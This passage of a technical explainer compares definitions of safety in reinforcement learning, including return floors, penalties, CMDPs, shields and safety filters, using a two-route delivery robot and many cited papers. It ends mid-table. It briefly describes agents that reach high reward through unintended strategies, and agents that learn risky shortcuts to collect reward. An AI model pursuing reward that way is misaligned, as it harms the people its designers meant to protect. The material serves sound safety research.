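The sum runs over the possible next states. P is the true probability of reaching a given next state, which the agent doesn't know, and p is the average of P under the agent's beliefs. If the agent knows an action's probabilities, the penalty is zero. If it believes there is an 80% chance that a move always works and a 20% chance that it never does, the penalty is −0.32.

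With these penalties included, the calculated chance of getting home is never higher than the true chance under the agent's beliefs, so any policy that passes the stricter test is δ-safe. The algorithm first finds the best policy for getting home, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a known model. It then solves a CMDP to find the best exploration policy that keeps the calculated chance at δ or above. Both steps are fast, and the agent repeats them after each move because new observations may change which actions are safe.

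The test also rejects some policies that are safe enough. In one of the paper's examples, an agent on a grid must decide whether to move east. An unseen square has five equally likely heights, one of which would block the way back, so the true chance of getting home is 80%. The algorithm overestimates the risk of failure by a factor of two, so it goes east only when δ is 0.6 or lower. If a user set δ to 0.8, the agent would not go east, even though the move meets that requirement.

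### Exploring grids and Mars

In the grid experiments, each square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can drop down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees only the squares next to it. An agent driven by exploration bonuses alone tends to jump into a pit and stay there. The safe agent first checks that it can climb back out. Once it has seen a way back, it makes a move that it had classified as unsafe.

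The full version of the paper reports tests on randomly generated grids, from 1,000 runs on 10 × 10 grids to 20 runs on 40 × 40 grids. The researchers made some squares inaccessible to vary how easily the agent could get stuck. Adding the safety constraint increased the share of the grid that agents uncovered, because an agent that can't leave a pit stops exploring.

The larger experiment simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, using height data from a satellite. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but only climb slopes of up to 5 degrees, so it could enter many craters but not get out. Instructions from Earth take 16.6 minutes to arrive, and the authors note that a rover at top speed could travel about 20 metres in that time. It therefore needs to judge some risks by itself.

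The researchers measured how much each rover learned about the terrain by how much its uncertainty, calculated as entropy, fell over 15,000 steps.

| Safety level | Reduction in entropy | Average planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| δ = 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| δ = 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No safety constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, and even the most cautious of the other rovers learned more than twice as much as it did. A rover that used the average environment without the penalties did as badly as the unconstrained one, although its safety level was nominally 0.98.

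Even among the constrained rovers, a stricter safety requirement meant learning less. Lowering δ from 0.98 to 0.70 let the rover learn almost five times as much, but it meant accepting up to a 30% chance that the rover couldn't get home. Few space agencies would take that risk with an expensive rover. At a δ of 1, safe exploration was impossible. The results come from a single area, so the exact trade-off could be quite different elsewhere, but they show that an algorithm can enforce a limit on irreversible mistakes without referring to how much reward the policy earns.

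### Near-optimal flights

Moldovan and Abbeel wrote another paper in 2012, *Risk Aversion in Markov Decision Processes via Near-Optimal Chernoff Bounds*, whose title sounds closer to the fraction criterion. It is about decisions that people can make only once, where a good average is little help. One example is a flight from Shreveport, Louisiana, to Rafael Hernández Airport in Puerto Rico. One plan has an expected travel time of 12 hours 21 minutes, but an 8% chance of taking 22 hours. Another takes less than 16 hours 19 minutes with 99% probability.

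The paper proposes minimising a quantity that covers both kinds of preference. If X is the total cost, here travel time, the quantity is the lowest value, over all θ > 0, of

θ log E[exp(X/θ)] − θ log δ

The exponential gives extra weight to runs with very high costs. The probability that the cost reaches or exceeds this quantity is at most δ. At δ = 1, the quantity equals the expected cost, and as δ approaches 0, it approaches the worst possible cost. A lower δ therefore makes the traveller more cautious, whereas in the safe exploration paper a higher δ makes the agent more cautious.

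"Near-optimal" means that the algorithm finds a policy whose value for this quantity is within a chosen ε of the lowest possible value. In the flight experiments, ε was 10 minutes. This is an additive margin rather than a fraction, and it doesn't define safety. A traveller who wanted a guarantee would look at the 99% figure instead.

### What the two works support

A writer can cite both García and Fernández and Moldovan and Abbeel's workshop paper for the idea that a policy is safe when its expected return is at least a number the designer chose. Moldovan and Abbeel's 2012 paper supports this idea only in passing, when it lists expected total reward above a threshold among the other criteria its method can handle. Its main definition of safety concerns the agent's chance of returning to its home state.

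Neither work supports the condition J(π) ≥ κJ*. The survey comes closest to mentioning the optimum when it describes two properties of environments studied by Ryabko and Hutter. An environment is "recoverable" if the optimal policy is still achievable after any finite series of mistakes, and "value-stable" if the agent can also get back to the optimal level of reward quickly. Both properties describe environments, whereas the condition applies to policies, and both refer to the full optimum rather than a fraction of it.

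δ-safety can be expressed as a fraction of the optimal return when the only reward is 1 for getting home after recall. If the agent can stay at home, the best expected return is 1, so a δ-safe policy earns at least a fraction δ of the optimum. This works only because nothing except getting home is rewarded. It gives no reason to think that a policy with 90% of the optimal return on another task, such as collecting cans, is safe.

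Later authors tend to cite the survey for a broader idea of safety. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez adopt its general definition of safe reinforcement learning. Bista cites it, along with two newer works, when describing a field concerned with performing well while respecting safety requirements, and adds that safety "is not merely another reward term". A criterion based only on the return is hard to reconcile with that view.

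A designer can set α = κJ* under the survey's definition, since α can be any number. It is accurate to cite the survey for the threshold, but the fraction should be presented as an added choice. It is also an odd choice for the case García and Fernández describe, where the designer wants to improve a reasonably good existing policy. The designer can measure that policy's return and set α slightly below it, but doesn't know J*.

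## What a minimum return guarantees and what it permits

Suppose a delivery robot can take one of two routes. Route A always earns 90. Route B earns 100 on 99% of runs, but on the other 1% the robot crashes and earns nothing, so B averages 99. That makes B the optimal policy, with J* = 99.

With a retained fraction κ of 0.95, the return floor is 94.05. Route B passes and route A fails, so the only route that counts as safe is the one on which the robot sometimes crashes. At κ = 0.9, the floor is 89.1 and both routes pass. Raising κ from 0.9 to 0.95 therefore rules out the route without crashes, even though a designer might expect a higher κ to be more cautious.

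The reward does penalise crashing, since the robot loses the 100 it would have earned. But a 1% chance of losing 100 lowers B's average return by only 1, and B yields 10 more than A whenever the robot arrives.

### Putting a price on the crash

Suppose the designer scores a run with a crash as −1,000 instead of 0. B's average falls to 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000, which is 89. A is now optimal, J* is 90, and the 95% floor is 85.5. The routes are now ranked correctly, but B still passes because its average is 98.9% of A's.

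The floor does limit how often a robot can crash. Let p be the probability of a crash under some policy. If no run earns more than G, and a run with a crash earns at most −K, then the policy's average can be no higher than

J(π) ≤ (1 − p)G − pK = G − p(G + K)

A policy that passes also has J(π) ≥ κJ*. Putting the two together gives

p ≤ (G − κJ*) / (G + K)

In the example, G is 100, K is 1,000 and κJ* is 85.5, so the crash probability is at most 14.5/1,100, or about 1.3%. No tighter limit follows from these numbers alone, because a third route on which the robot crashed 1.3% of the time and earned 100 otherwise would average 85.7, which meets the minimum.

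| Return from a run with a crash | Average for A | Average for B | Floor at κ = 0.95 | Routes that pass | Highest crash probability the floor allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 99 | 94.05 | only B | 6.0% |
| −500 | 90 | 94 | 89.3 | both | 1.8% |
| −1,000 | 90 | 89 | 85.5 | both | 1.3% |
| −2,000 | 90 | 79 | 85.5 | only A | 0.7% |

The robot and the roads are the same in every row, and only the value assigned to a crash changes. That value determines which routes count as safe. Route A becomes optimal once the value falls below −900, but route B still counts as safe until it falls below −1,350.

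Raising κ reduces only part of the limit on crash probability. The numerator, G − κJ*, is the sum of G − J*, which is 10 here, and (1 − κ)J*, which is 4.5, and a higher κ shrinks only the second term. Even at κ = 1, the formula allows a crash probability of 10/1,100, or 0.9%, although the optimal route has no crashes. The 10 is the gap between the best possible run and the optimal average, and the formula gives the same limit whether slow driving or crashes cause that gap.

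The derivation uses nothing specific to crashes, so the same limit applies to any kind of run that earns −K or less. The derivation also works without the optimal return. If an absolute floor b replaces κJ*, the limit is (G − b)/(G + K).

### Penalties that make the best policy safe

Several papers work out how large a penalty must be for the optimal policy to avoid harm. *ROSARL* does this for undiscounted tasks in which every run ends in either a goal or an unsafe state. It defines a safe policy as one that, from every state, minimizes the probability of ending in an unsafe state.

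In the paper's simplest example, every move carries a penalty of 1, the goal is two moves away, and an unsafe state is one move away. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is no larger than for an ordinary move, the optimal agent goes straight there, because that way it finishes with the smallest total penalty. If the penalty is more than 2, the agent goes to the goal.

The general result depends on two properties of the environment. The diameter, D, is the largest expected number of steps that any policy sure to finish could take. The controllability, C, is the smallest difference that switching from one policy to another makes to the probability of a safe ending, measured in the state where the switch matters most. If the task's rewards lie between R_min and R_max, every optimal policy is safe as long as the reward for an unsafe ending is below both R_min and

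(R_min − R_max) × D/C

A longer task needs a heavier penalty because the agent has more reward to gain or lose along the way. A small C also requires a heavier penalty, because the agent's choices then only slightly change the probability of incurring the penalty.

If each of the robot's routes is treated as a single step with rewards from 0 to 100, D is 1 and C is 0.01, because the choice of route changes the crash probability by one percentage point. The formula then gives −10,000, far below the −900 at which A overtakes B. It is so much lower because the result covers every possible set of rewards between 0 and 100, including one where A earns nothing. The result also requires C to be above zero, which, taken literally, excludes any task with two equally safe policies, such as a version of the example with a second crash-free route.

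Calculating D and C would require information about every policy, so in *ROSARL* the agent estimates the penalty while it learns, as the gap between the lowest and highest rewards and state values it has seen. In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same rule and point out that it adds no settings for a designer to tune.

The shortcut leaves out C, which matters when harm is rare. On the two routes, the estimated penalty would be 100, so B would average 98 and remain the better choice. *ROSARL* argues that in random environments the penalty grows as accidents lower the agent's estimates. But B's average stays far above the lowest reward of 0, so the penalty would not grow.

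The method did well in tests where collisions were common. In one, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without touching hazards, and any collision gave a reward of −1 and ended the episode. The researchers averaged the results over 10 training runs per method. An ordinary learning algorithm and two that limit expected cost, with the limit set to zero, earned high returns but still collided relatively often because they had learned to collect reward quickly on short, risky paths. Adding the estimated penalty to the ordinary algorithm made it collide far less but also earn less. A minimum return set close to the highest return in this test could therefore have rejected the safest agent.

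The researchers varied the penalty from 0 to −5 in a small grid with a lava square, where random moves replaced a quarter of the agent's own. Small penalties produced unsafe policies, while large ones slowed learning.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, consider a different kind of danger, in which an accident becomes unavoidable before it happens. A car approaching a pedestrian too fast to stop hasn't hit anyone yet, but no action will prevent the collision. They assume that once an accident is unavoidable, it always happens within some number of steps, H, which for a car is roughly its stopping time. They also assume that actions have no random effects.

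After an accident, their agent receives −C at every step forever. (This C is a penalty, not controllability.) An unsafe action can therefore earn at most r_max per step for H steps and −C from then on. Staying safe earns at least r_min per step. The optimal policy never takes an unsafe action if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, C has to exceed only about 0.11 per step if H is 10, but 1.73 if H is 100. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves a similar result, with the caveat that the penalty may have to be enormous if the agent discounts the future heavily relative to how long an accident takes to unfold.

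The assumption about randomness excludes the two-route example, where the robot crashes by chance. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random environments in an appendix. In it, p is the highest probability of an accident that the designer accepts, and q is the lowest probability that an unacceptable action leads to an accident within H steps. Their formula works only if qγᴴ is greater than p, but they also note that q can't exceed p, so the extension as it stands gives no usable penalty.

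The practical algorithm learns a model of the environment, uses it to predict 10 steps ahead, and sets C from the rewards it has seen. On four simulated robots, with five training runs each, it earned at least as much reward as several existing safe learning methods that don't use a model, and had far fewer accidents. Fixing C at higher values led to fewer accidents but slower gains in reward.

A penalty large enough to make the optimal policy safe can still let an unsafe policy meet a return floor. If a run with a crash counts as −901, A is optimal, but B averages 89.99 and passes any test with κ up to 0.9998. A designer who wants every passing policy to be safe needs a much larger penalty.

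*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) studies agents whose objective also rewards varied choices, a common technique called entropy regularisation. A large enough penalty makes the best policy for these agents safe to within any tolerance the designer picks, but not perfectly safe.

### When near-optimal policies are also safe

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* gives a guarantee that does cover near-optimal policies. Its method, SAILR, needs a backup policy that is safe from the start state, such as braking to a halt. During training, a rule compares the estimated risk of each action the agent proposes with that of the backup policy. If the action's risk is higher by more than a set amount, the backup takes over, and the learning algorithm treats the run as having ended with a penalty R.

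Suppose training produces a policy π whose return in this modified task is within ε of the best possible. If the agent later runs without the rule, its probability of reaching an unsafe state satisfies

P(unsafe under π) ≤ P(unsafe under π with interventions) + ε/|R|

Replacing every action that would trigger an intervention with one that wouldn't avoids the penalty, and the agent loses nothing by continuing because the rewards in this setting are never negative. The change can raise the agent's return by at most ε, so its penalties averaged at most ε. The probability of triggering an intervention is therefore at most ε/|R|. A run that never triggers an intervention is no more dangerous than it would have been with the rule in place.

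Unlike the limit derived from G and K, this limit on the added risk goes to zero as the policy approaches the optimum. But the guarantee uses an additive margin, ε, and retaining a fixed fraction of a large optimal return can leave a large ε. The paper's rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so with γ at 0.99 the optimal return can reach 100. At that maximum, retaining 95% means an ε of 5. With the penalty of 1 in the paper's main theorem, the formula then limits the added risk to 500%, which doesn't restrict it. Limiting the added risk to one percentage point would require a κ of 0.9999 or a penalty of 500.

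The result for the two routes is better than this general formula suggests. Suppose the rule intervenes whenever the robot chooses B, and each intervention carries a penalty of 10. A policy that chooses B a fraction q of the time has an expected return of 90(1 − q) − 10q, or 90 − 100q. To keep this at or above 85.5, it can choose B at most 4.5% of the time. If the rule is then removed, the robot crashes on at most 0.045% of runs. A penalty of 10 for each intervention achieves more than a penalty of 1,000 for each crash because it applies every time the robot takes the risk, not only when it crashes. However, someone has to supply a rule that identifies B as the riskier route.

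The proof also requires every state to have at least one action that doesn't trigger an intervention. An appendix illustrates why with an agent that earns 1 for entering a state where every action triggers an intervention, and 0 for its only alternative. With γ at 0.99, the optimal policy enters that state unless the penalty is greater than about 1.01. A penalty that comes many steps after the reward is discounted more, so no single finite penalty is enough for every such task.

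The experiments suggest that this condition matters in practice. One task rewarded a simulated two-legged runner for speed but required part of its body to stay between two heights. The researchers compared a rule that looked one step ahead with rules that planned 16 steps ahead. With the one-step rule, the runner broke no limits in training but was consistently unsafe in deployment, once the rule was removed. The researchers think this was probably because some states had no acceptable action. With the longer planning, the runner stayed safe in deployment. All the versions had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than standard constrained methods. Larger penalties lowered the return in deployment and improved safety, as the theory predicts.

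Keeping the rule in place after training removes the link between return and safety. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues assume a perfect safety filter, which overrides an action only if that action could take the agent out of the largest region where it can stay safe forever. They prove that a policy within ε of the optimum in the filtered task never fails when run with the same filter, and that its return is within ε of the best safe policy's. With such a filter, the robot could only take route A. Even a terrible policy would be safe, so the return would measure only performance. Their agents had no violations in training on standard simulated tasks and matched or beat unfiltered ones. However, building a perfect filter requires knowing exactly which actions could lead to failure.

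### Harm that the reward omits or misstates

So far the reward has included some penalty for the crash. Suppose a crash also injures a pedestrian, but the reward records only the lost delivery. B averages 99, which is 100% of the optimal return. If a run with that injury should have scored −10,000 in total, B's true average is −1, compared with 90 for A.

An understated crash penalty still gives some protection. If the designer enters −1,000 when the true figure is −10,000, the 1.3% limit on the crash probability still holds, because it depends only on the recorded reward. But that limit may be far looser than the designer would have wanted. The third route, with a 1.3% chance of a crash, meets the minimum return with a recorded average of 85.7, but its true average is about −31.

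A minimum return doesn't protect against harm that has no effect on the reward, such as when the can-collecting robot gets no penalty for knocking people over. A harmful run can then earn as much as the best run, so −K equals G and the denominator G + K is zero.

The reward in many standard test environments implicitly includes some safety. Simulated walking robots, for example, often receive a constant bonus for every time step they stay upright. Thomas and colleagues removed this bonus from three of their tasks, which left a reward for moving forward minus a small penalty for effort. The version of their algorithm without a penalty for falling learned about as quickly as the safe version but had more accidents. Falls still affected the total reward in these tasks, because a fall ended the run and the robot lost whatever it would have earned afterwards.

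One of the SAILR tasks has a sharper conflict. It rewards a simulated robot for moving quickly around a circle with a radius of 5, but the robot has to stay within 2.5 of the centre line, so most of the circle is out of bounds. The reward formula has no term for going beyond that limit.

In both cases the researchers knew which harm the reward left out. A designer may also fail to foresee how an agent will earn its reward. *Golden Handcuffs Make Safer AI Agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) addresses agents that obtain high rewards through new and unintended strategies. Its agent treats a very large loss as possible, even though the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long period of high rewards, the agent becomes wary of unfamiliar schemes that might lead to this loss, and a safe mentor takes control if the predicted value drops below a threshold. This approach doesn't require designers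 to list every harm in advance. A return floor does almost the opposite, because an unintended strategy that earns a high reward easily meets it.

### Would a correct reward be enough?

One reply is that the reward is at fault in all these cases. If it fully penalised every harm, a policy that did a lot of harm couldn't have a high return. *ROSARL* argues along these lines and cites the "reward hypothesis" from Sutton and Barto's textbook, which holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected total of a single number. On this view, designers should improve the reward instead of adding a separate measure of harm.

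Suppose that −1,000 is the correct value for a run with a crash. The reply is then partly right. B is only slightly worse than A, and a designer who finds a 1% chance of crashing intolerable doesn't actually accept that value. But the reward hypothesis is about maximising, and a robot that maximised this reward would take A. The fraction allows the robot to fall 4.5 short of A's 90, whether the shortfall comes from crashes or delays. Both B and a slow route that always earned 86 would pass, so you can't tell from a pass whether the robot is going to crash.

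Even if the reward function weighs every outcome correctly, the number of crashes that a fractional floor permits depends on rewards unrelated to crashing. Suppose every run also delivers medicine worth 1,000, whether or not the robot crashes on the way back. A now earns 1,090, B averages 1,089, and a run with a crash earns 0. The 95% floor is 1,035.5. The permitted loss is 5% of the optimal return, so it grows as the robot does more good overall. Here the highest crash probability allowed rises from 1.3% to 5.9%, although a crash does as much damage as before.

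Researchers also rarely base the penalty on the harm itself. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the comparison agents lose either 1 or 1,000 for each step outside the safe region, with all other settings the same. The SAILR experiments used penalties of 2 and 0.1, which the researchers found by tuning by hand until every method performed well. These penalties are reasonable for comparing algorithms, but they don't estimate how much harm an accident would do.

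*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) tunes its penalty more systematically. For each environment, the researchers tried a range of weights and kept the one with the best average score over the last 100 runs, on a performance measure hidden from the agent. This works in a test environment whose designers have already decided what good behaviour is. In other settings, a designer would need a reliable measure of the harm before setting the penalty's weight.

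A designer can also work backwards from an acceptable crash probability p, since the limit derived earlier gives

K ≥ (G − κJ*)/p − G

To guarantee at most one crash per 1,000 runs on the original routes, the designer has to count a run with a crash as −14,400. The designer needs to know G and J* to calculate this value, and has to recalculate it whenever either changes. A direct limit on the crash probability would not require either number.

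## Limits on cost and on the probability of harm

A designer who wants the delivery robot to crash on at most 0.5% of its runs can set that as a limit. The robot then earns as much reward as it can within the limit, and the designer doesn't have to decide how many points to deduct for a crash. This kind of limit is a risk constraint, which restricts a measure of harm that is kept separate from the reward.

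Route A always earns 90, while route B averages 99 but ends in a crash on 1% of runs, so only A stays within the limit. The robot can average more than 90 by tossing a coin before each run and taking B on heads and A on tails. It then crashes on 0.5% of runs and averages 94.5, the most that any policy can average within the limit.

| Policy | Average return | Crash probability | At least 95% of the optimal return | At most 0.5% crashes | No crashes |
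|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the depot | 0 | 0% | fails | passes | passes |
| Always take A | 90 | 0% | fails | passes | passes |
| Toss a coin | 94.5 | 0.5% | passes | passes | fails |
| Always take B | 99 | 1% | passes | fails | fails |

The robot that never leaves the depot meets both limits on crashes, just as an agent that never leaves home is always δ-safe. Usefulness has to come from maximising the return within the limit, and a learning algorithm may stop far short of the maximum. A designer who cares about both harm and return can limit harm and also require a minimum return, or can minimise harm among the policies that reach a high enough return.

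### From expected cost to no harm at all

The usual framework for risk constraints is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the form of Geibel's problem with the battery-powered robot. Most authors write it with an upper limit on cost:

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where C(π) is the expected total cost of a run and d is the limit. If a crash costs 1 and ends the run, the expected cost equals the crash probability, so setting d to 0.005 leads to the coin toss again.

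The expected total cost and the probability of a crash differ if the algorithm discounts costs. With γ at 0.99, a crash on the 600th step adds about 0.002 to the total, so a robot certain to crash at that point would meet a limit of 0.005. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025) argue more generally in *SPoRt* that many applications need a limit on the probability that a run breaks a safety rule, which a limit on expected discounted cost doesn't provide.

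Expected cost also doesn't measure how harm is spread across runs. Suppose one robot scrapes a wall on every run, at a cost of 1. Another does no damage on 99% of runs and damage with a cost of 100 on the rest. Both have an expected cost of 1. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) distinguishes them by averaging cost over only the worst runs, and the designer chooses what share of runs to include. Over the worst 1%, the first robot's average cost is 1 and the second's is 100, so a CVaR limit of 10 rules out only the second.

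For a harm that either happens or doesn't, a limit on CVaR adds little to a limit on the probability of harm. Route B's crashes all fall in the worst 5% of its runs, where the average cost is 0.2. Limiting that average to 0.1 therefore has the same effect as limiting the crash probability to 0.5%.

A probability limit caps the chance that a run ever reaches an unsafe state. Moldovan and Abbeel's δ-safety is a limit of this kind, with failure to get home as the harm. Probability limits ignore severity, so a 5% limit on the chance of any damage would reject the robot that scrapes walls and accept the one that occasionally does damage worth 100. The common ranking of probability limits as stricter than CVaR, and CVaR as stricter than expected cost, is only a rough guide, because much depends on the numbers and on which states the designer counts as unsafe.

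The strictest requirement is a probability of exactly zero, which leaves only route A and the depot. Oh and colleagues, whose safety filter enforces this requirement, object that limits on expected cost or CVaR generally permit failures on individual runs. Any probability limit above zero also permits them. Even if an algorithm never lets a policy exceed its 0.5% limit, the robot can still crash once in 200 runs. Calling a constraint "hard" therefore requires further explanation unless it bans all violations.

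### Letting the algorithm set the price

A common way to solve a CMDP is with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as a price per unit of cost. The algorithm looks for a policy that maximises

J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

and adjusts λ as it learns. If the policy's cost is above the limit, λ goes up. If the cost is below the limit, λ goes down, though never below zero.

Taking route B instead of A gains 9 and adds 0.01 to the expected cost, so the two routes are equally good when λ is 900. The designer sets the 0.5% limit, and the algorithm finds λ. If a successful delivery by route B earned 200, λ would have to rise to 10,800, but the designer could keep the same limit.

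During learning, however, the policy can be on either side of the limit. At prices below 900 the best policy always chooses B, and at prices above 900 it always chooses A. A simple algorithm that followed the current best policy would switch between the two. It would meet the limit on average, but about half its runs would use a policy that breaks it. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues note in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that CMDP methods that learn by interacting with the environment don't usually guarantee that the constraint is met during learning, and may take many unsafe actions before they converge.

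Some CMDP methods stay within the limit throughout. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* does so with high probability, but it needs a policy that is safe from the start and a bound on the initial model's error. The algorithm samples a set of plausible models of the environment and uses a policy only if its expected cost is below the limit by a margin in every model.

The researchers tried a practical version on a remote-controlled race car that chose actions 60 times a second and had to drive round a pile of tyres. They had trained the system beforehand on recorded drives. The cost was the energy the car lost in collisions. In three repetitions, the car stayed within its cost limit while learning and earned more reward than its starting policy. A version that checked only the average prediction had higher costs.

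### How a shield blocks actions

A shield checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks actions that are too risky. The original shields allow only actions that cannot lead to harm. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to probability limits. They assume that the designer knows the transition probabilities that matter for safety. Their method works as follows:

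1. For every state, calculate the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state that any policy could achieve from there. The calculation is approximate, so the method uses a figure that is slightly too high rather than too low.
2. Give the agent a risk budget at the start of each run, equal to the limit.
3. At each step, have the agent choose an action, or the odds of several actions, and assign a budget to each possible next state.
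4. Allow the choice only if the average of those budgets, weighted by probability, is no more than the current budget. No state may get a budget below its figure from step 1.

Suppose the robot makes two deliveries per run and the limit for the whole run is 1%. A crash is an unsafe state, so its budget has to be 1. If the robot takes B first, the possible crash uses 0.01 × 1, which is the entire budget. The robot then has no budget left if it arrives, so the shield blocks B for the second delivery. If the robot takes A first, it keeps its 1% and can take B second.

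Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the agent learns under the shield stays within the limit during and after training. The limit applies to each run, so 1,000 training runs at 0.5% could include about five crashes. They also prove that the best policy under the shield approaches the best policy within the limit as the figures from step 1 become more accurate. The second proof assumes that at least one policy is safer than the limit requires.

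The shield was tested in six simulated environments, with limits from 0.1% to 5%. In two of them, an agent had to cross a grid containing lava, and 4% of its moves went in a random direction. An ordinary agent learned almost immediately to head straight for the goal, which was too risky. The shielded agent took longer but found the safer way across. In all six environments, the shielded agents stayed within the limit throughout training. Two CMDP algorithms, one of which used a Lagrange multiplier, also seemed to learn the limit, but neither earned a good return in every environment.

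### Why the agent has to commit in advance

The agent has to assign budgets even to states it might never reach. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows why something like this is necessary. It proves that a shield that only observes what the agent does cannot guarantee a limit on the probability of harm without interfering with at least one safe policy.

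Suppose a coin toss sends an agent to either the left room or the right room. Each room has one action that is certain to cause harm, and the limit on the probability of harm is 50%. A policy that takes the harmful action in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both causes harm every time. When the agent is about to take the harmful action in the left room, a shield cannot check what the agent would have done in the right one. Budgets solve this problem because the agent has to divide its risk between the rooms before the coin lands.

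Heck and colleagues also criticise a popular, simpler shield, which blocks any action that is too much riskier than the safest alternative. This shield can't guarantee that the total risk stays within a given limit, because small risks can add up. Heck and colleagues propose shields that start out cautious and allow more actions as they learn which policies the agent might follow. These shields always keep the risk within the limit, but they may need a large record of past situations and actions before they allow much.

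Budgets also have a drawback, because they give the agent far more choices to learn about. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) avoids this by splitting the risk limit across time steps in advance. As in SAILR, a backup policy can take over from the agent. The agent may take an action only if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is below that step's share of the limit.

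In four environments with known transition probabilities, they compared this method with the 2025 shield, on which they had both worked.

| Environment | Required probability of safety | RECREG: return | RECREG: safety | 2025 shield: return | 2025 shield: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | −21.4 | 95.1% | −26.0 | 99.0% |
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 1.00 | 100% | 0.93 | 97.8% |
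| Colour bomb | 99% | 26.3 | 99.7% | 19.0 | 98.5% |
| Small Pac-Man | 99% | 0.995 | 99.7% | 0.966 | 99.3% |

The two figures slightly below the requirement are within the margin of error. RECREG earned more in every environment, although its rule can be stricter than necessary. The rule applies to each action separately, so with a 0.5% limit RECREG would always block route B and earn 90, whereas the budget method allows the coin toss and earns 94.5. In these tests, the benefit of an easier learning problem outweighed that loss.

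Goodall and Belardinelli also tested a version of their method on the Atari game *Seaquest*, where a submarine has to rescue divers without running out of oxygen. In five training runs for each of two safety rules, this version earned more reward than the other methods and rarely broke the rules. An agent with no safety constraint also rarely broke one of the rules, because that rule closely matched good play.

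### Filters that allow no violations

Oh and colleagues proved that an agent with a perfect safety filter can do as well as the best policy that never fails. On the two routes, that policy earns the robot 90, which is 9 less than always taking B. This loss comes from the ban on failure, and the filter adds no further loss.

The proof requires every run to start in a region where the agent can stay safe forever. If every available action has some tiny chance of causing harm, no such region exists and a perfect filter is impossible. Absolute safety is often unattainable, which Heck and colleagues give as a reason for developing probability limits.

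Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car, with five training runs in each of two tasks. The first filter simulated each proposed action and checked that the car could still come to a safe stop afterwards. It allowed no violations. The second relied on a neural network's estimate of whether the car was safe, and allowed some violations, though fewer than an unfiltered agent or a CMDP algorithm had. In a task that rewarded fast driving around a circle, the first filter also led to the highest return, possibly because the agent didn't waste training time driving into walls.

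In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained agents to cross a slippery grid with lava and averaged the results over five runs. Shielded agents had few accidents. The unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training, so a definition of safety that required only a minimum return might well have counted it as safe.

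### When nobody knows the risks

The designer rarely knows the exact crash probability. Suppose engineers send the robot along route B 200 times and it never crashes. A shield that relied only on the observed crash rate of zero would treat B as safe and allow it every time. But if the true crash rate were 1%, the robot would still have about a 13% chance of completing 200 runs without a crash.

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) replace each estimated probability with a range that very likely contains the true value. The shield then assumes the worst value in the range. A formula in *SPoRt* gives a suitable upper end of the range for the two-route example. After N runs without a violation, the violation probability is at most p with confidence 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. After 200 such runs, p is about 1.5% at 95% confidence. To stay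 within 0.5%, the robot could therefore take B on only a third of its runs, for an average return of about 93. More data would narrow the range, and the permitted share would approach a half.

In the 2026 paper's experiments, the shielded agents stayed safe and their returns improved with more samples. Agents whose shields used single estimates sometimes exceeded the limit. But the method needs data from earlier runs or a simulator, and collecting data can be dangerous. For example, 200 runs along B cause two crashes on average.

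RECREG can learn the probabilities while it trains, but its guarantee then holds only if the agent has tried every action in every state many times. Some of those actions may be ones the shield should block.

### Trading a safety guarantee for speed

Cloete and colleagues' method, Safe Policy Ratio, needs no model of the environment. It starts from an existing base policy and limits how far a new policy can depart from it. In every state, the new policy can make an action at most α times as likely as the base policy does. If the base policy breaks the safety rule with probability at most p₀ and a run lasts T steps, then

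P(violation under the new policy) ≤ p₀ × αᵀ

Each step can make any particular harmful run at most α times as likely, so over T steps the factor is αᵀ.

Suppose the robot's base policy takes route B on 10% of runs and so crashes on 0.1%. Choosing a route is a single step, so an α of 5 limits the new policy's crash rate to 0.5%, and it can take B on up to half of its runs. If the base policy never took B, the new one couldn't either, because five times zero is zero.

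The guarantee weakens quickly over longer runs. In the main experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal within 21 steps without entering a hazard. This rule covers usefulness as well as harm, since a robot that stood still would break it. About 10,000 test runs of the base policy gave a p₀ of 0.9%.

At an α of 1.12, the guaranteed limit had already risen to 10%, but the robot reached the goal only 2.1% faster. At about 1.25, the limit reached 100% and guaranteed nothing. The robot was much safer than these limits implied, since a limit calculated from 1,000 test runs of the new policy stayed at around 2.5% across this range. With α at 100, a policy trained under the constraint was 14.3% faster and the limit from test runs was still about 2.5%, but Cloete and colleagues could establish that limit only by running the policy. Most of the possible gain in speed therefore required values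 of α too high for the advance guarantee to cover.

### Compared with a return floor

| | Return floor, κJ* | Limit on expected cost | Probability limit with a shield | No violations, with a filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
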